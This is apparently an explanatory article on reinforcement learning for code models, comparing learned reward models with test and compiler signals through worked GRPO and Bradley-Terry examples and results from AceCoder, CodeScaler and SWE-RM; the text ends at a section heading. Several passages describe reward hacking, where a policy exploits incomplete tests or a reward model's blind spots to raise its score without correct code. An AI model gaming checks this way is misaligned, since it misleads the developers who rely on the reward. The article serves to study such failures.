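# When learned reward models beat ground-truth execution signals, and what that implies

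## What are execution signals and learned rewards, and how does training use them?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. In programming and mathematics, developers can often compute the score mechanically by compiling the program, running it against tests, or comparing the final answer with a known one. An execution signal is a score that comes from compiling or running the output. The alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that has learned to score outputs without running them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, gives the usual advice to use a mechanical check wherever the task allows one and to keep reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, which programs mostly cannot check.

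Some results go against that advice. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on pass/fail verdicts and found that training with it produced a better coding model than training with the verdicts themselves. This is puzzling because the verdicts were the reward model's only evidence about which programs worked, so one would expect it to imitate them imperfectly at best.

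### One training step

A training prompt might ask for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of whole numbers. The model being trained, called the policy, samples several complete answers, called rollouts. Sampling involves chance, so the rollouts differ. One might sort the list, another might loop through it, and a third might contain a typo. If the policy is an agent that edits files and runs commands, a rollout includes all of those actions. A reward function then gives each rollout a number. The training algorithm receives this number but no explanation for it, and changes the policy's weights to make well-rewarded rollouts more probable and the rest less so. This cycle repeats over thousands of problems.

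Zhu, Guo and colleagues used a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as do many of the later experiments. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the central formula, which leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / s

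Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the resulting advantage. The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing program gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. A passing program's advantage is larger when fewer programs pass. It would be about +2.65 if only one passed, and +1 if four did. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

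*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) explains that the group mean is a sensible yardstick because it estimates the reward the policy should expect on a given problem. PPO, an older method, trains a separate network to predict this reward. GRPO estimates it by averaging, which requires sampling several answers per problem. To keep each update small, the algorithm stops crediting a change once the probability of an output has moved beyond a set ratio, and it penalizes the policy for drifting far from a fixed reference copy.

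### Three mechanical checks

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A reward based on compilation measures whether the text is a well-formed program. A function that returns the smallest number in the list compiles even if the task asks for something else. In the literature, "compiler feedback" often covers more than compilation. For example, the compiler signal that Zhu, Guo and colleagues describe is whether a program passes all its test cases.

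Unit tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. The reward can be all-or-nothing, so that passing nine tests out of ten earns zero, or it can be the fraction of tests passed. Roitman's sample code uses the fraction, running each test separately with a five-second limit. Either way, the tests measure behaviour only on the inputs that someone thought to include.

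Math tasks usually use an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer from the rollout, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Some checkers compare text, some allow a numerical tolerance and some use computer algebra. The method matters because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. An answer checker also does not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

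### Correctness and passing

All three checks measure something other than correctness, which is the property developers care about. A correct program does what the specification requires on every permissible input, but a program need only do so on the inputs in the test suite to pass. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) calls this difference the coverage gap, since the specification covers an unlimited set of inputs while the reward is an average over a finite list of tests.

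The second-largest-value problem shows how easily a wrong program can pass its tests. Suppose the suite has three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [10, 7] should give 7, and [4, 9, 6, 1] should give 6. A program that sorts the list in ascending order and returns the second-to-last entry passes all three, but on [5, 5, 4] it returns 5 when the right answer is 4. This program is a false positive, a wrong output that the check accepts. A false negative is a correct output that the check rejects, which happens when a test accepts only one answer though the problem allows several, or when the reference is wrong.

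GRPO cannot distinguish these cases. If one of the two passing programs in the worked example is the faulty sorter, it receives +1.73, the same as the correct one. If one of the six failing programs is correct but failed because of a bad test, it receives −0.58, the same as the broken ones. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false positives.

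### How a network learns to score programs

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Roitman describes the standard change, in which engineers replace the output layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, read after the last token of the prompt and answer. The network then has to learn which answers deserve high numbers.

Learned reward models for code are most often trained on pairs of programs, one good and one bad. For *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected programs that a policy had written during reinforcement learning on a set of 24,000 problems. They paired programs that passed every test for their problem with programs that failed at least one. They also used programs written for other problems as bad examples, which trained the reward model to take the problem into account as well as the code.

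The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r⁺ is the network's score for the passing program and r⁻ its score for the failing one, the model sets the probability that the first is the better of the two at:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻))

Training minimizes the loss, −log P. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. If the passing program leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is larger. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the absolute level of a score is arbitrary and no particular value separates right from wrong. This is not a problem for GRPO, because it subtracts the group mean anyway.

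Another design keeps the language model's own vocabulary. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, gave a model the full record of an agent's attempt to repair a piece of software and trained it to answer with a single token, YES for a successful repair and NO for a failed one. The labels again came from running tests. To obtain a graded score they took the probabilities of the two tokens and computed:

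score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Such scores lie between 0 and 1, so they look like the chance that the repair works. They can be read that way only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Roughly three quarters of the attempts that score about 0.75 should then succeed.

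With either design, the training loop receives a graded score instead of a 0 or a 1. The table adds invented reward model scores for the same eight programs, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Program | Test result | Advantage from tests | Reward model's score | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | +1.73 | 0.9 | +1.67 |
| 2 | pass | +1.73 | 0.8 | +1.33 |
| 3 | fail | −0.58 | 0.6 | +0.67 |
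| 4 | fail | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.33 |
| 5 | fail | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.67 |
| 6 | fail | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.67 |
| 7 | fail | −0.58 | 0.1 | −1.00 |
| 8 | fail | −0.58 | 0.1 | −1.00 |

The scores distinguish between programs that got the same test result. They also make program 3 more likely after the update, even though it failed. That is an improvement if program 3 is correct and the test was bad, and perhaps also if it is one small mistake away from correct. But if it only looks like good code, the update teaches the policy to write programs that look good.

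### The case for trusting the check

That last possibility is why most practitioners prefer execution. *What Broke & Why* describes a reward model as an approximation with holes that the policy can find, whereas flattery doesn't work on a program that runs tests. The handbook adds that a mechanical check takes almost no resources and returns the same score every time. Srivastava and Aggarwal go further: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." As late as November 2026, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) assumed that "In mathematics and code the verifier is exact" and placed the problem in other fields, where developers have to rely on proxies. Gupta and Joshi dispute the assumption but confirm that it is widespread, and they count the report on DeepSeek-R1 among its sources. DeepSeek switched to rule-based rewards for that reasoning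 model because they resist reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the achievement it was supposed to measure.

A test suite does return the same verdict on the same program (barring timeouts and programs that behave randomly), and elegant comments will not change it. But a check can be repeatable and wrong every time, as the three tests above are about the faulty sorter. The verdict is therefore "exact" if the goal is to pass those tests, but not necessarily if the goal is a correct program. Srivastava and Aggarwal acknowledge this a few lines after the sentence about compilers, where they warn that a policy will exploit whatever an incomplete suite leaves uncovered. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents built on Alibaba's Qwen models, says that unit tests are relatively robust but measure only a small part of what the user wants, while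 judges built from language models measure more of it but become less reliable as the policy grows stronger.

A reward model cannot predict the tests' verdicts better than the tests themselves. The DeepSeek result is still logically possible, because the reward model might be a more accurate measure of correctness than the tests, or it might be no more accurate but easier to learn from.

### What it means to beat the check

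A claim that a learned reward beats an execution signal can refer to any of three outcomes. The trained policy may reach a higher final score, solving more problems it has not seen before. It may reach a given score in fewer steps, whether or not it ends up ahead. Or training may be more stable, with fewer runs in which performance rises and then suddenly collapses. A reward can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others, and experiments by Shum and colleagues illustrate all three. Their best run solved 54.8% of the tasks in a standard software-repair benchmark, against 51.8% for a run trained on tests alone. A run trained on the learned score alone improved faster at the start than the tests-only run but converged less well. A poorly calibrated reward model made training collapse, although it had seemed just as good as a well-calibrated one at picking the best of several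 finished attempts.

Final scores also need careful interpretation, because the benchmarks that supply them run tests too. A policy that "solves" more problems has passed more held-out test suites, which is better evidence of correctness than its training reward but still not proof. The training reward is a poor basis for comparison. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which wrong programs passed the tests, which inflated the reward but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged.

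Researchers also differ in whether they use learned judges to replace tests or to supplement them. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues ran no tests during reinforcement learning. Their policy received only the reward model's score, except that malformed code failed a syntax check and received zero. In their best run, Shum and colleagues combined the learned score with test results. A repair that passed its tests earned 1 plus the learned score, and a completed repair that failed them earned the learned score alone, so a failure could never earn more than a pass. With such a hybrid reward, the tests still separate passing rollouts from failing ones, and the judge only ranks rollouts within each group. A judge that replaces the tests must also separate correct rollouts from incorrect ones, and its mistakes directly affect the policy update.

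## Have reward models trained on test results beaten the tests themselves?

The two rewards are simplest to compare on self-contained programming problems, where the policy writes one program and a test suite checks it. Reward models have beaten the tests in some of these experiments and lost in others. The largest measured win is 4.2 percentage points of average benchmark score, and the largest loss for a reward model trained on test results is 3.8 points.

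### An early win with few details

The first prominent win for a reward model came in June 2024 from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Zhu, Guo and colleagues collected about 40,000 coding and mathematics prompts to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with test cases for each coding prompt. They decided against using the test results directly as the reward because some prompts had only a few tests, which left part of the required behaviour unchecked, and they expected the results to be "noisy and sub-optimal". Instead they trained a reward model on the test results, because they considered such a model more robust and better at generalizing.

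They then compared the two rewards on two in-house sets of problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The policy trained with the reward model clearly did better, and the team used that reward in all its later experiments.

The published evidence for this is a single chart. Zhu, Guo and colleagues do not give the reward model's size, the number of programs it learned from, or how many of the 40,000 prompts were about code. They report no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap was luck. Outsiders cannot rerun the comparison because the problem sets are private. The result is good evidence that a capable team preferred the reward model after trying both, but weak evidence about the size of the advantage.

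### A reward model that mostly lost

*AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more detailed comparison, in which the tests beat the reward models more often than not.

The team started from 124,000 existing coding questions. GPT-4o mini rewrote each question in the style of LeetCode and generated about 20 test cases for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so the team had a stronger coding model solve each question and removed every test that its solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. About 87,000 questions remained, with an average of 16 tests each.

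To train the reward model, they sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba coding model, and ran the tests on each. They paired two programs if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests, the worse one passed at least one, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points. This gave about 300,000 pairs, in which even the better program could fail some tests.

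Zeng and colleagues then trained each of three starting models twice, once with the reward model's score and once with the all-or-nothing test reward. The table shows the percentage of benchmark problems each policy solved, with the reward model's result first. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python functions, and their "Plus" versions add more and harder tests. BigCodeBench requires using software libraries, and LiveCodeBench consists of competition problems.

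| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 83.5 / 84.1 | 83.5 / 84.1 | 89.0 / 90.9 |
| HumanEval Plus | 77.4 / 77.4 | 75.6 / 78.0 | 84.1 / 84.8 |
| MBPP | 83.1 / 80.2 | 80.2 / 82.3 | 86.0 / 84.1 |
| MBPP Plus | 71.2 / 68.3 | 67.2 / 69.3 | 72.8 / 71.7 |
| BigCodeBench, completion | 46.8 / 46.8 | 41.9 / 48.6 | 50.4 / 50.9 |
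| BigCodeBench, completion, hard | 16.9 / 15.5 | 14.9 / 18.2 | 18.9 / 23.0 |
| BigCodeBench, instructions | 39.0 / 40.2 | 36.8 / 43.2 | 42.0 / 43.3 |
| BigCodeBench, instructions, hard | 14.9 / 15.5 | 16.2 / 18.2 | 19.6 / 19.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.3 / 30.1 | 25.7 / 28.5 | 35.0 / 34.9 |
| Average | 51.5 / 50.9 | 49.1 / 52.3 | 55.3 / 55.9 |
| Average before this training | 49.6 | 44.4 | 55.2 |

Training with the reward model gave a higher average score than training with tests for one of the three starting models, by 0.6 points, and a lower average for the other two. Most of the 0.6-point lead came from MBPP. The reward model did clearly worse with the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and training with tests gave higher scores on all nine benchmarks. Training with the reward model also lowered the base model's scores on four of the nine. On the full BigCodeBench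 completion task, for example, the score fell from 45.8 to 41.9, while training with tests raised it to 48.6.

Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. Another possibility is that the reward model scored the base model's programs less accurately because it was trained on programs from an instruction-trained model. But that would not explain why it worked best with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose programs it was not trained on either.

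The same reward model worked well for best-of-N selection, raising the average score from 40.9 to 49.3 when it chose the best of 64 programs by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Best-of-N selection uses the reward model once, to score programs that already exist, whereas reinforcement learning uses it thousands of times and changes the policy after each batch. The policy can therefore drift towards programs that the reward model scores too highly.

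These results also complicate DeepSeek's reasoning. If flaws in the tests were enough for a reward model to beat them, AceCoder's reward model should have won easily, because language models wrote its tests and another language model checked them.

### A broader win

CodeScaler, the reward model from Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, had a higher average than pass/fail training in all six of their comparisons. To build it, they first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on pass/fail rewards, using GRPO for 250 steps on the 24,000 problems of DeepCoder, each of which has at least five tests and an official solution that passes them all. The policy wrote eight programs per problem. They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps and used the 52,574 pairs from the rest to further train an existing general-purpose reward model.

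In these pairs, unlike AceCoder's, the good program had to pass every test, and both programs came from a policy partway through reinforcement learning. The reward model was therefore trained on the mistakes such a policy makes.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues added mismatched examples, with code written for another problem, until they made up about 30% of the training data. On held-out examples that included mismatches, this raised the chance that a randomly chosen good example outscored a randomly chosen bad one from 91.1% to 99.0%. Raising the share of mismatches to 50% brought no further gain.

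Syntax needed separate treatment. Code that does not parse always fails its tests, but a reward model may like the look of it. The training loop therefore gives zero to any answer that splits its code over several blocks or fails a syntax check. Valid code receives

R = ln(1 + e^z)

where z is the reward model's raw score. The result is always above zero, so valid code always earns more than broken code. This matters because raw scores can be negative, as they were for 32% of rollouts at the start of training. If valid programs had kept those scores, the policy could have improved its reward by writing code that did not parse.

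The formula leaves high scores almost unchanged, so a raw score of 10 stays at about 10. It compresses low scores toward zero, so −3 becomes 0.05 and −6 becomes 0.002. In a group with some good programs, the differences among the bad ones nearly vanish. If the whole group is bad, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges those differences again.

The next table gives average scores on four benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, MBPP, and two sets of competition problems, CodeContests and Codeforces. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight programs per problem and averaged the results.

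| Training problems | Policy | Before training | Pass/fail reward | CodeScaler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.96 | 37.01 | 38.56 | +1.55 |
| DeepCoder | Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.79 | 39.12 | 43.35 | +4.23 |
| KodCode | Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.96 | 33.54 | 35.26 | +1.72 |
| KodCode | Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.79 | 37.73 | 39.44 | +1.71 |
| rStarCoder | Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.96 | 35.43 | 36.07 | +0.64 |
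| rStarCoder | Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.79 | 38.42 | 40.60 | +2.18 |

CodeScaler also beat tests in 21 of the 24 comparisons on individual benchmarks, including every one on Codeforces. Its largest gain was on MBPP, where the 14B policy trained on DeepCoder scored 81.61 with CodeScaler and 75.45 with tests.

The two DeepCoder rows bear most directly on the puzzle because they compare the reward model, CodeScaler, with the tests it learned from. In the other four rows, CodeScaler had an advantage because it had learned from DeepCoder's tests, which are better than the KodCode and rStarCoder tests that the pass/fail runs relied on. Both of those collections are synthetic. GPT-4o wrote the solutions and the tests for KodCode, and rStarCoder accepts an expected output if most of 16 machine-written solutions agree on it.

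An experiment by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues shows how much this matters. They trained a second reward model on programs and test results from KodCode, then used each reward model to train the 8B policy on rStarCoder problems. The last column shows the results of their pass/fail run on the same problems.

| Benchmark | Reward model from DeepCoder | Reward model from KodCode | rStarCoder's own tests |
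|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.50 | 23.79 | 23.30 |
| CodeContests | 30.75 | 28.19 | 29.44 |
| Codeforces | 15.95 | 11.58 | 13.19 |

The reward model trained on KodCode's tests did worse than rStarCoder's tests on two of the three benchmarks. The advantage of learned rewards on synthetic problems therefore seems to depend on training the reward model on good tests.

The DeepCoder result also has weaknesses. CodeScaler took more training to produce, since the team had to complete a pass/fail run before it could train the reward model. The tables also give only one score per setting and don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Sampling eight programs per problem reduces the noise in measuring a policy, but another training run might produce a better or worse policy. This variation could account for much of a 1.55-point lead. It is less likely to explain a 4.23-point lead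 or six wins out of six, although the six runs are not independent because they all used the same reward model.

A reward model can also score programs for problems that have no tests. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, added them to DeepCoder's 24,000 and trained the 8B policy on the mixture. Its average rose to 39.60, which is 1.04 points higher than after training on DeepCoder's problems alone. The 14.64-point gain they emphasize is measured against the untrained model.

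### What separated the winner from the losers

On the DeepCoder problems, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues also tried AceCoder's reward model and Skywork-Reward-V2, the general-purpose model from which they had built CodeScaler. Both did worse than the tests on average. With the 14B policy, AceCoder's model averaged 38.17 and Skywork's 35.08, against 39.12 for the tests. In that run, AceCoder's model beat the tests on MBPP, 81.22 to 75.45, but lost on the harder Codeforces problems, 13.35 to 20.79.

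Both reward models did badly on the larger set of 44,000 problems. Training with Skywork's collapsed, as the policy's responses became extremely long and its reward fell quickly. Training with AceCoder's did not collapse, but the policy got steadily worse. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results from tests than from reward models. Its test-based reward gives partial credit for passing some of the tests, with extra weight for tests that few programs pass, and adds a separate reward for passing every test.

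Zhu, Zhou and colleagues' experiments with the 8B policy on DeepCoder help explain why CodeScaler did better. The table ranks the rewards by the average score they produced. The second row is the average of the four benchmark results in their component ablation, which adds the parts of a method one at a time.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Skywork's reward model | 29.33 |
| Skywork's reward model with the syntax check and transform | 32.00 |
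| AceCoder's reward model | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B parameters | 35.40 |
| Pass/fail tests | 37.01 |
| CodeScaler, 4B parameters | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B, with looser labels | 37.94 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 38.56 |

The syntax check and the transform together added 2.7 points to Skywork's result, which still left it five points behind the tests. Replacing Skywork's reward model with CodeScaler added another 6.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional training on programs with test results. The ablation did not include CodeScaler without the syntax check and transform, so it is unclear how much they contribute to CodeScaler's result.

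The reward model's size also mattered. The smallest version of CodeScaler did 1.6 points worse than the tests, and the 4B version did about as well as them. Only the 8B version clearly beat the tests, and it was as large as the policy it was training.

The "looser labels" row tests one possible reason for AceCoder's losses. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues counted a program as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests, which they argue adds noise because such programs may contain real errors. The change lowered results by 0.6 points on average, though it improved them on CodeContests and Codeforces, and the reward model still beat the tests. So AceCoder's similar labelling rule probably wasn't its main problem. Its machine-written tests are a more likely cause, given how poorly the reward model trained on KodCode did, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to be sure.

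Best-of-N results were a poor guide to how well the reward models worked in training. When the models were used to choose among eight finished programs, Skywork's averaged 41.17, AceCoder's 40.48, the 4B CodeScaler 39.82 and the 1.7B CodeScaler 38.16. Yet the two small CodeScalers beat both of the others as training rewards. The 8B CodeScaler was best at both selection and training. Shum and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch with software-repair agents.

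### Rewards with no trusted tests behind them

Good tests take a lot of work to write, and for many problems developers have only synthetic ones. *CodeRM-NT* (Xia, Zhang and Sun, 2026) built a reward model for that situation without using tests. A language model judged candidate programs as part of a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many alternative continuations and spends most of its effort on those that have scored well so far. The reward model learned from the search's scores to estimate whether a Python program works.

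They then trained five starting models with this reward and with synthetic unit tests, and measured the results on six benchmarks.

| Starting model | Synthetic tests | CodeRM-NT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 47.4 | 48.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 56.2 | 56.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.1 | 62.2 | +0.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 57.5 | 58.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1 | 72.7 | +0.6 |

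All five averages favour the reward model, but by small amounts. Of the 30 individual comparisons, it won 19, tied three and lost eight. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points, and a few problems could reverse some of these wins. The comparison also includes only synthetic tests. It suggests that a learned reward can replace weak tests without reducing performance, a more modest claim than DeepSeek's or CodeScaler's.

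Another way to avoid human-written tests is to train a model to write tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a 4B model to write unit tests and used the results of running them as the reward for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which improved about as much as it did with ground-truth tests. This reward is partly learned, because a trained model chooses the inputs and expected outputs, but it still depends on running the policy's program and checking what it outputs.

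A reward that isn't learned can also beat tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trains DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that refines a whole passage of code over several rounds instead of producing it word by word. One reward came from running tests and another from static checking, which uses fixed rules to find defects without running the code. The policy trained with static checking scored 67.1 on HumanEval, against 53.9 for the one trained with tests. It was ahead by less than a point on MBPP and LiveCodeBench, and was about 9% faster per rollout.

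Static checking measures correctness more crudely than testing does, so its win suggests that a reward can be less accurate than the tests and still be easier to learn from, at least for a policy that rarely passes them. The evidence is one large gain on one model, though, and finer feedback does not always help. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) confirms that rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives many rollouts intermediate scores, but Wang and colleagues found that such a reward can produce a worse final policy than the all-or-nothing one.

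### Keeping the tests and adding a critic

Developers who have good tests can use them together with a learned reward model. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on execution whenever possible and using other signals only to make it less sparse. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, September 2026) followed a similar plan, training a second model, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic reads each program, writes a short diagnosis and predicts whether the program will pass. After every batch it learns from the actual test results, so it keeps up with the policy's changing mistakes.

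The critic's score changes the advantage of each rollout only as far as it agrees with the tests:

Ãᵢ = Aᵢ + α ρ Sᵢ

Aᵢ is the usual advantage from the tests, and Sᵢ is the advantage computed the same way from the critic's scores. The weight α is fixed at 0.5. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between test results and critic scores within the group. It is near 1 if the critic ranks passing programs above failing ones and near 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the tests.

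Suppose the invented reward model scores for the eight programs in the earlier worked example had come from a critic. Their Spearman rank correlation with the test results is about 0.77, so the critic's advantages get a weight of 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.38. Program 3, which failed its tests but got a score of 0.6, had an advantage of −0.58 from the tests and +0.67 from the scores. Its combined advantage is about −0.32, so the update still makes it less likely, but less strongly than the other failures. Program 7 also failed its tests, and the critic rated it poorly, so its advantage goes from −0.58 to about −0.96.

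The design limits how much the critic can help or harm the policy. If program 3 is correct but the test wrongly failed it, the policy still learns to avoid that program. If all eight programs fail, the test results do not vary, so there is no correlation to compute and the formula provides no basis for using the critic to rank them.

Cao and He compared this hybrid reward with tests alone on six programming benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B, the hybrid averaged 48.3 and tests alone averaged 44.9. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the averages were 49.2 and 45.9. The hybrid scored higher on every benchmark for both models, even though the tests-only runs used 16 rollouts per problem and the hybrid runs used eight. The hybrid also reached the tests-only run's final accuracy in roughly 40% fewer training steps.

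These gains are larger than most of CodeScaler's, but they don't show whether the critic could have replaced the tests, because the hybrid policy had both. They do show that the critic added something useful to the test results. Cao and He list a baseline that replaces the critic's written diagnosis with a plain reward model score, which would help to show whether the diagnosis matters, but their two main results tables omit it.

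## Does a learned reward also help agents that repair whole software projects?

A learned reward helps these agents when developers use it alongside the tests. In three projects, agents trained on test results plus a learned score solved 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points more tasks on a standard benchmark than agents trained on test results alone. There is less evidence for replacing the tests with a learned reward, and the two direct comparisons found little difference.

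### Why repository tasks are harder to score

The agent starts with a copy of a software project and an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature. It searches the files, edits code and runs commands, sometimes for 100 steps, and then submits a patch, a set of changed lines. Most of the experiments below measure success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked tasks of this kind from Python projects.

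Running tests for a whole software project takes far more infrastructure than running them for a self-contained program. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-World* that each project needs its own container, an isolated environment with the right version of every library. Installation procedures differ between projects and often break, and reinforcement learning needs many containers at once. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, describes training on execution results with 1,024 rollouts per batch, 64 for each of 16 tasks.

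The tests are also less suitable as a reward. They usually come from the change that fixed the issue in the real project, so their author wrote them to check one particular fix. Shum and colleagues point out that such tests are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue, and that few teams carefully validate tests written by models. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples of tests that require a typo in the output and task descriptions that refer to private chats. Tests can also accept wrong patches, and *CodeMidas* (2026) cites documented cases of this in SWE-bench.

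### How Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM

SWE-RM, released in December 2025 by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, scores a repair without running anything. To train it, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 rollouts by two Qwen3-Coder models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They removed incomplete and malformed rollouts and labeled each of the remaining 100,000 or so by whether its patch passed the tests that had failed before the fix.

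They also dropped every task that no rollout had solved, because such tasks typically have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This filter removes some false negatives from the labels, but it cannot find tests that accept wrong patches.

SWE-RM reads the whole rollout, including the output of every command, along with the final patch, so it needs a large context window. A context window is the amount of text a model can read at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows how many rollouts fit in windows of different sizes, and how many tasks the policy solved when the reward model chose the best of 32 attempts.

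| Context window (tokens) | Rollouts it could score | Tasks solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

With the smallest context window, selection did no better than a single attempt, in which Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67.0% of the tasks. Earlier reward models for this kind of work mostly had windows of 32,000 tokens, which are too small for seven out of eight of these rollouts.

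Training the reward model on more rollouts also improved selection, up to about 25,000 rollouts, and changed little after that. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes chose worse patches as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong patch is selected if it gets the highest score.

### Adding the score to the test result

The full formula for the hybrid reward includes a penalty for unfinished rollouts. With s for SWE-RM's score, which lies between 0 and 1, it is:

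R = 1 + s, if the patch passes the tests

R = s, if the agent finishes but the patch fails

R = s − 0.5, if the agent does not finish

An unfinished rollout earns between −0.5 and 0.5, so it can still outrank a finished failure whose score is more than 0.5 lower. The table applies the formula to four invented rollouts for one task.

| Rollout | Outcome | Score s | Hybrid reward | Advantage from tests | Advantage from hybrid |
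|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.00 | +1.22 |
| 2 | pass | 0.4 | 1.4 | +1.00 | +0.60 |
| 3 | fail | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| 4 | unfinished | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.00 | −1.41 |

In this group, the tests still determine which rollouts become more likely, and the score only changes by how much. The judge's score matters more when every rollout fails. Four finished failures with scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 would all have an advantage of zero under tests alone. Under the hybrid reward, their advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00, so the best-scoring failure is reinforced more strongly than either passing rollout in the table. Ranking every pass above every failure therefore does not by itself guarantee that the policy is optimized for the same goal as under tests alone.

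### Four rewards compared

Shum and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, on examples of agent work, then used it to test the reward. They sampled 16 rollouts per task and left out tasks that were too easy or too hard. They trained it with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages the same way but limits each update according to the probability of the whole rollout instead of each token.

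After about 100 training steps, the hybrid run scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the tests-only run scored 51.8%, a difference of 15 tasks. The tests-only run improved slowly and levelled off early. The run trained on SWE-RM's score alone started faster but converged less well, and the published chart gives no final figure for it. The run that collapsed used a poorly calibrated reward model trained on only 5,000 rollouts.

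They also measured the four policies on other benchmarks. Two of these cover several programming languages, and Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
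| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone and tests alone score within 0.4 points of each other on three benchmarks, and SWE-RM is 1.3 points ahead on the fourth. Only the hybrid of the two has a clear lead. This is a weaker result for learned rewards than CodeScaler's, where the reward model alone beat the tests.

The hybrid leads on all five benchmarks, so an easy set of test problems is unlikely to explain the result. But all five scores come from the same trained policy, and Shum and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so some of the lead could still be due to luck in training.

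### Why best-of-N results do not predict training results

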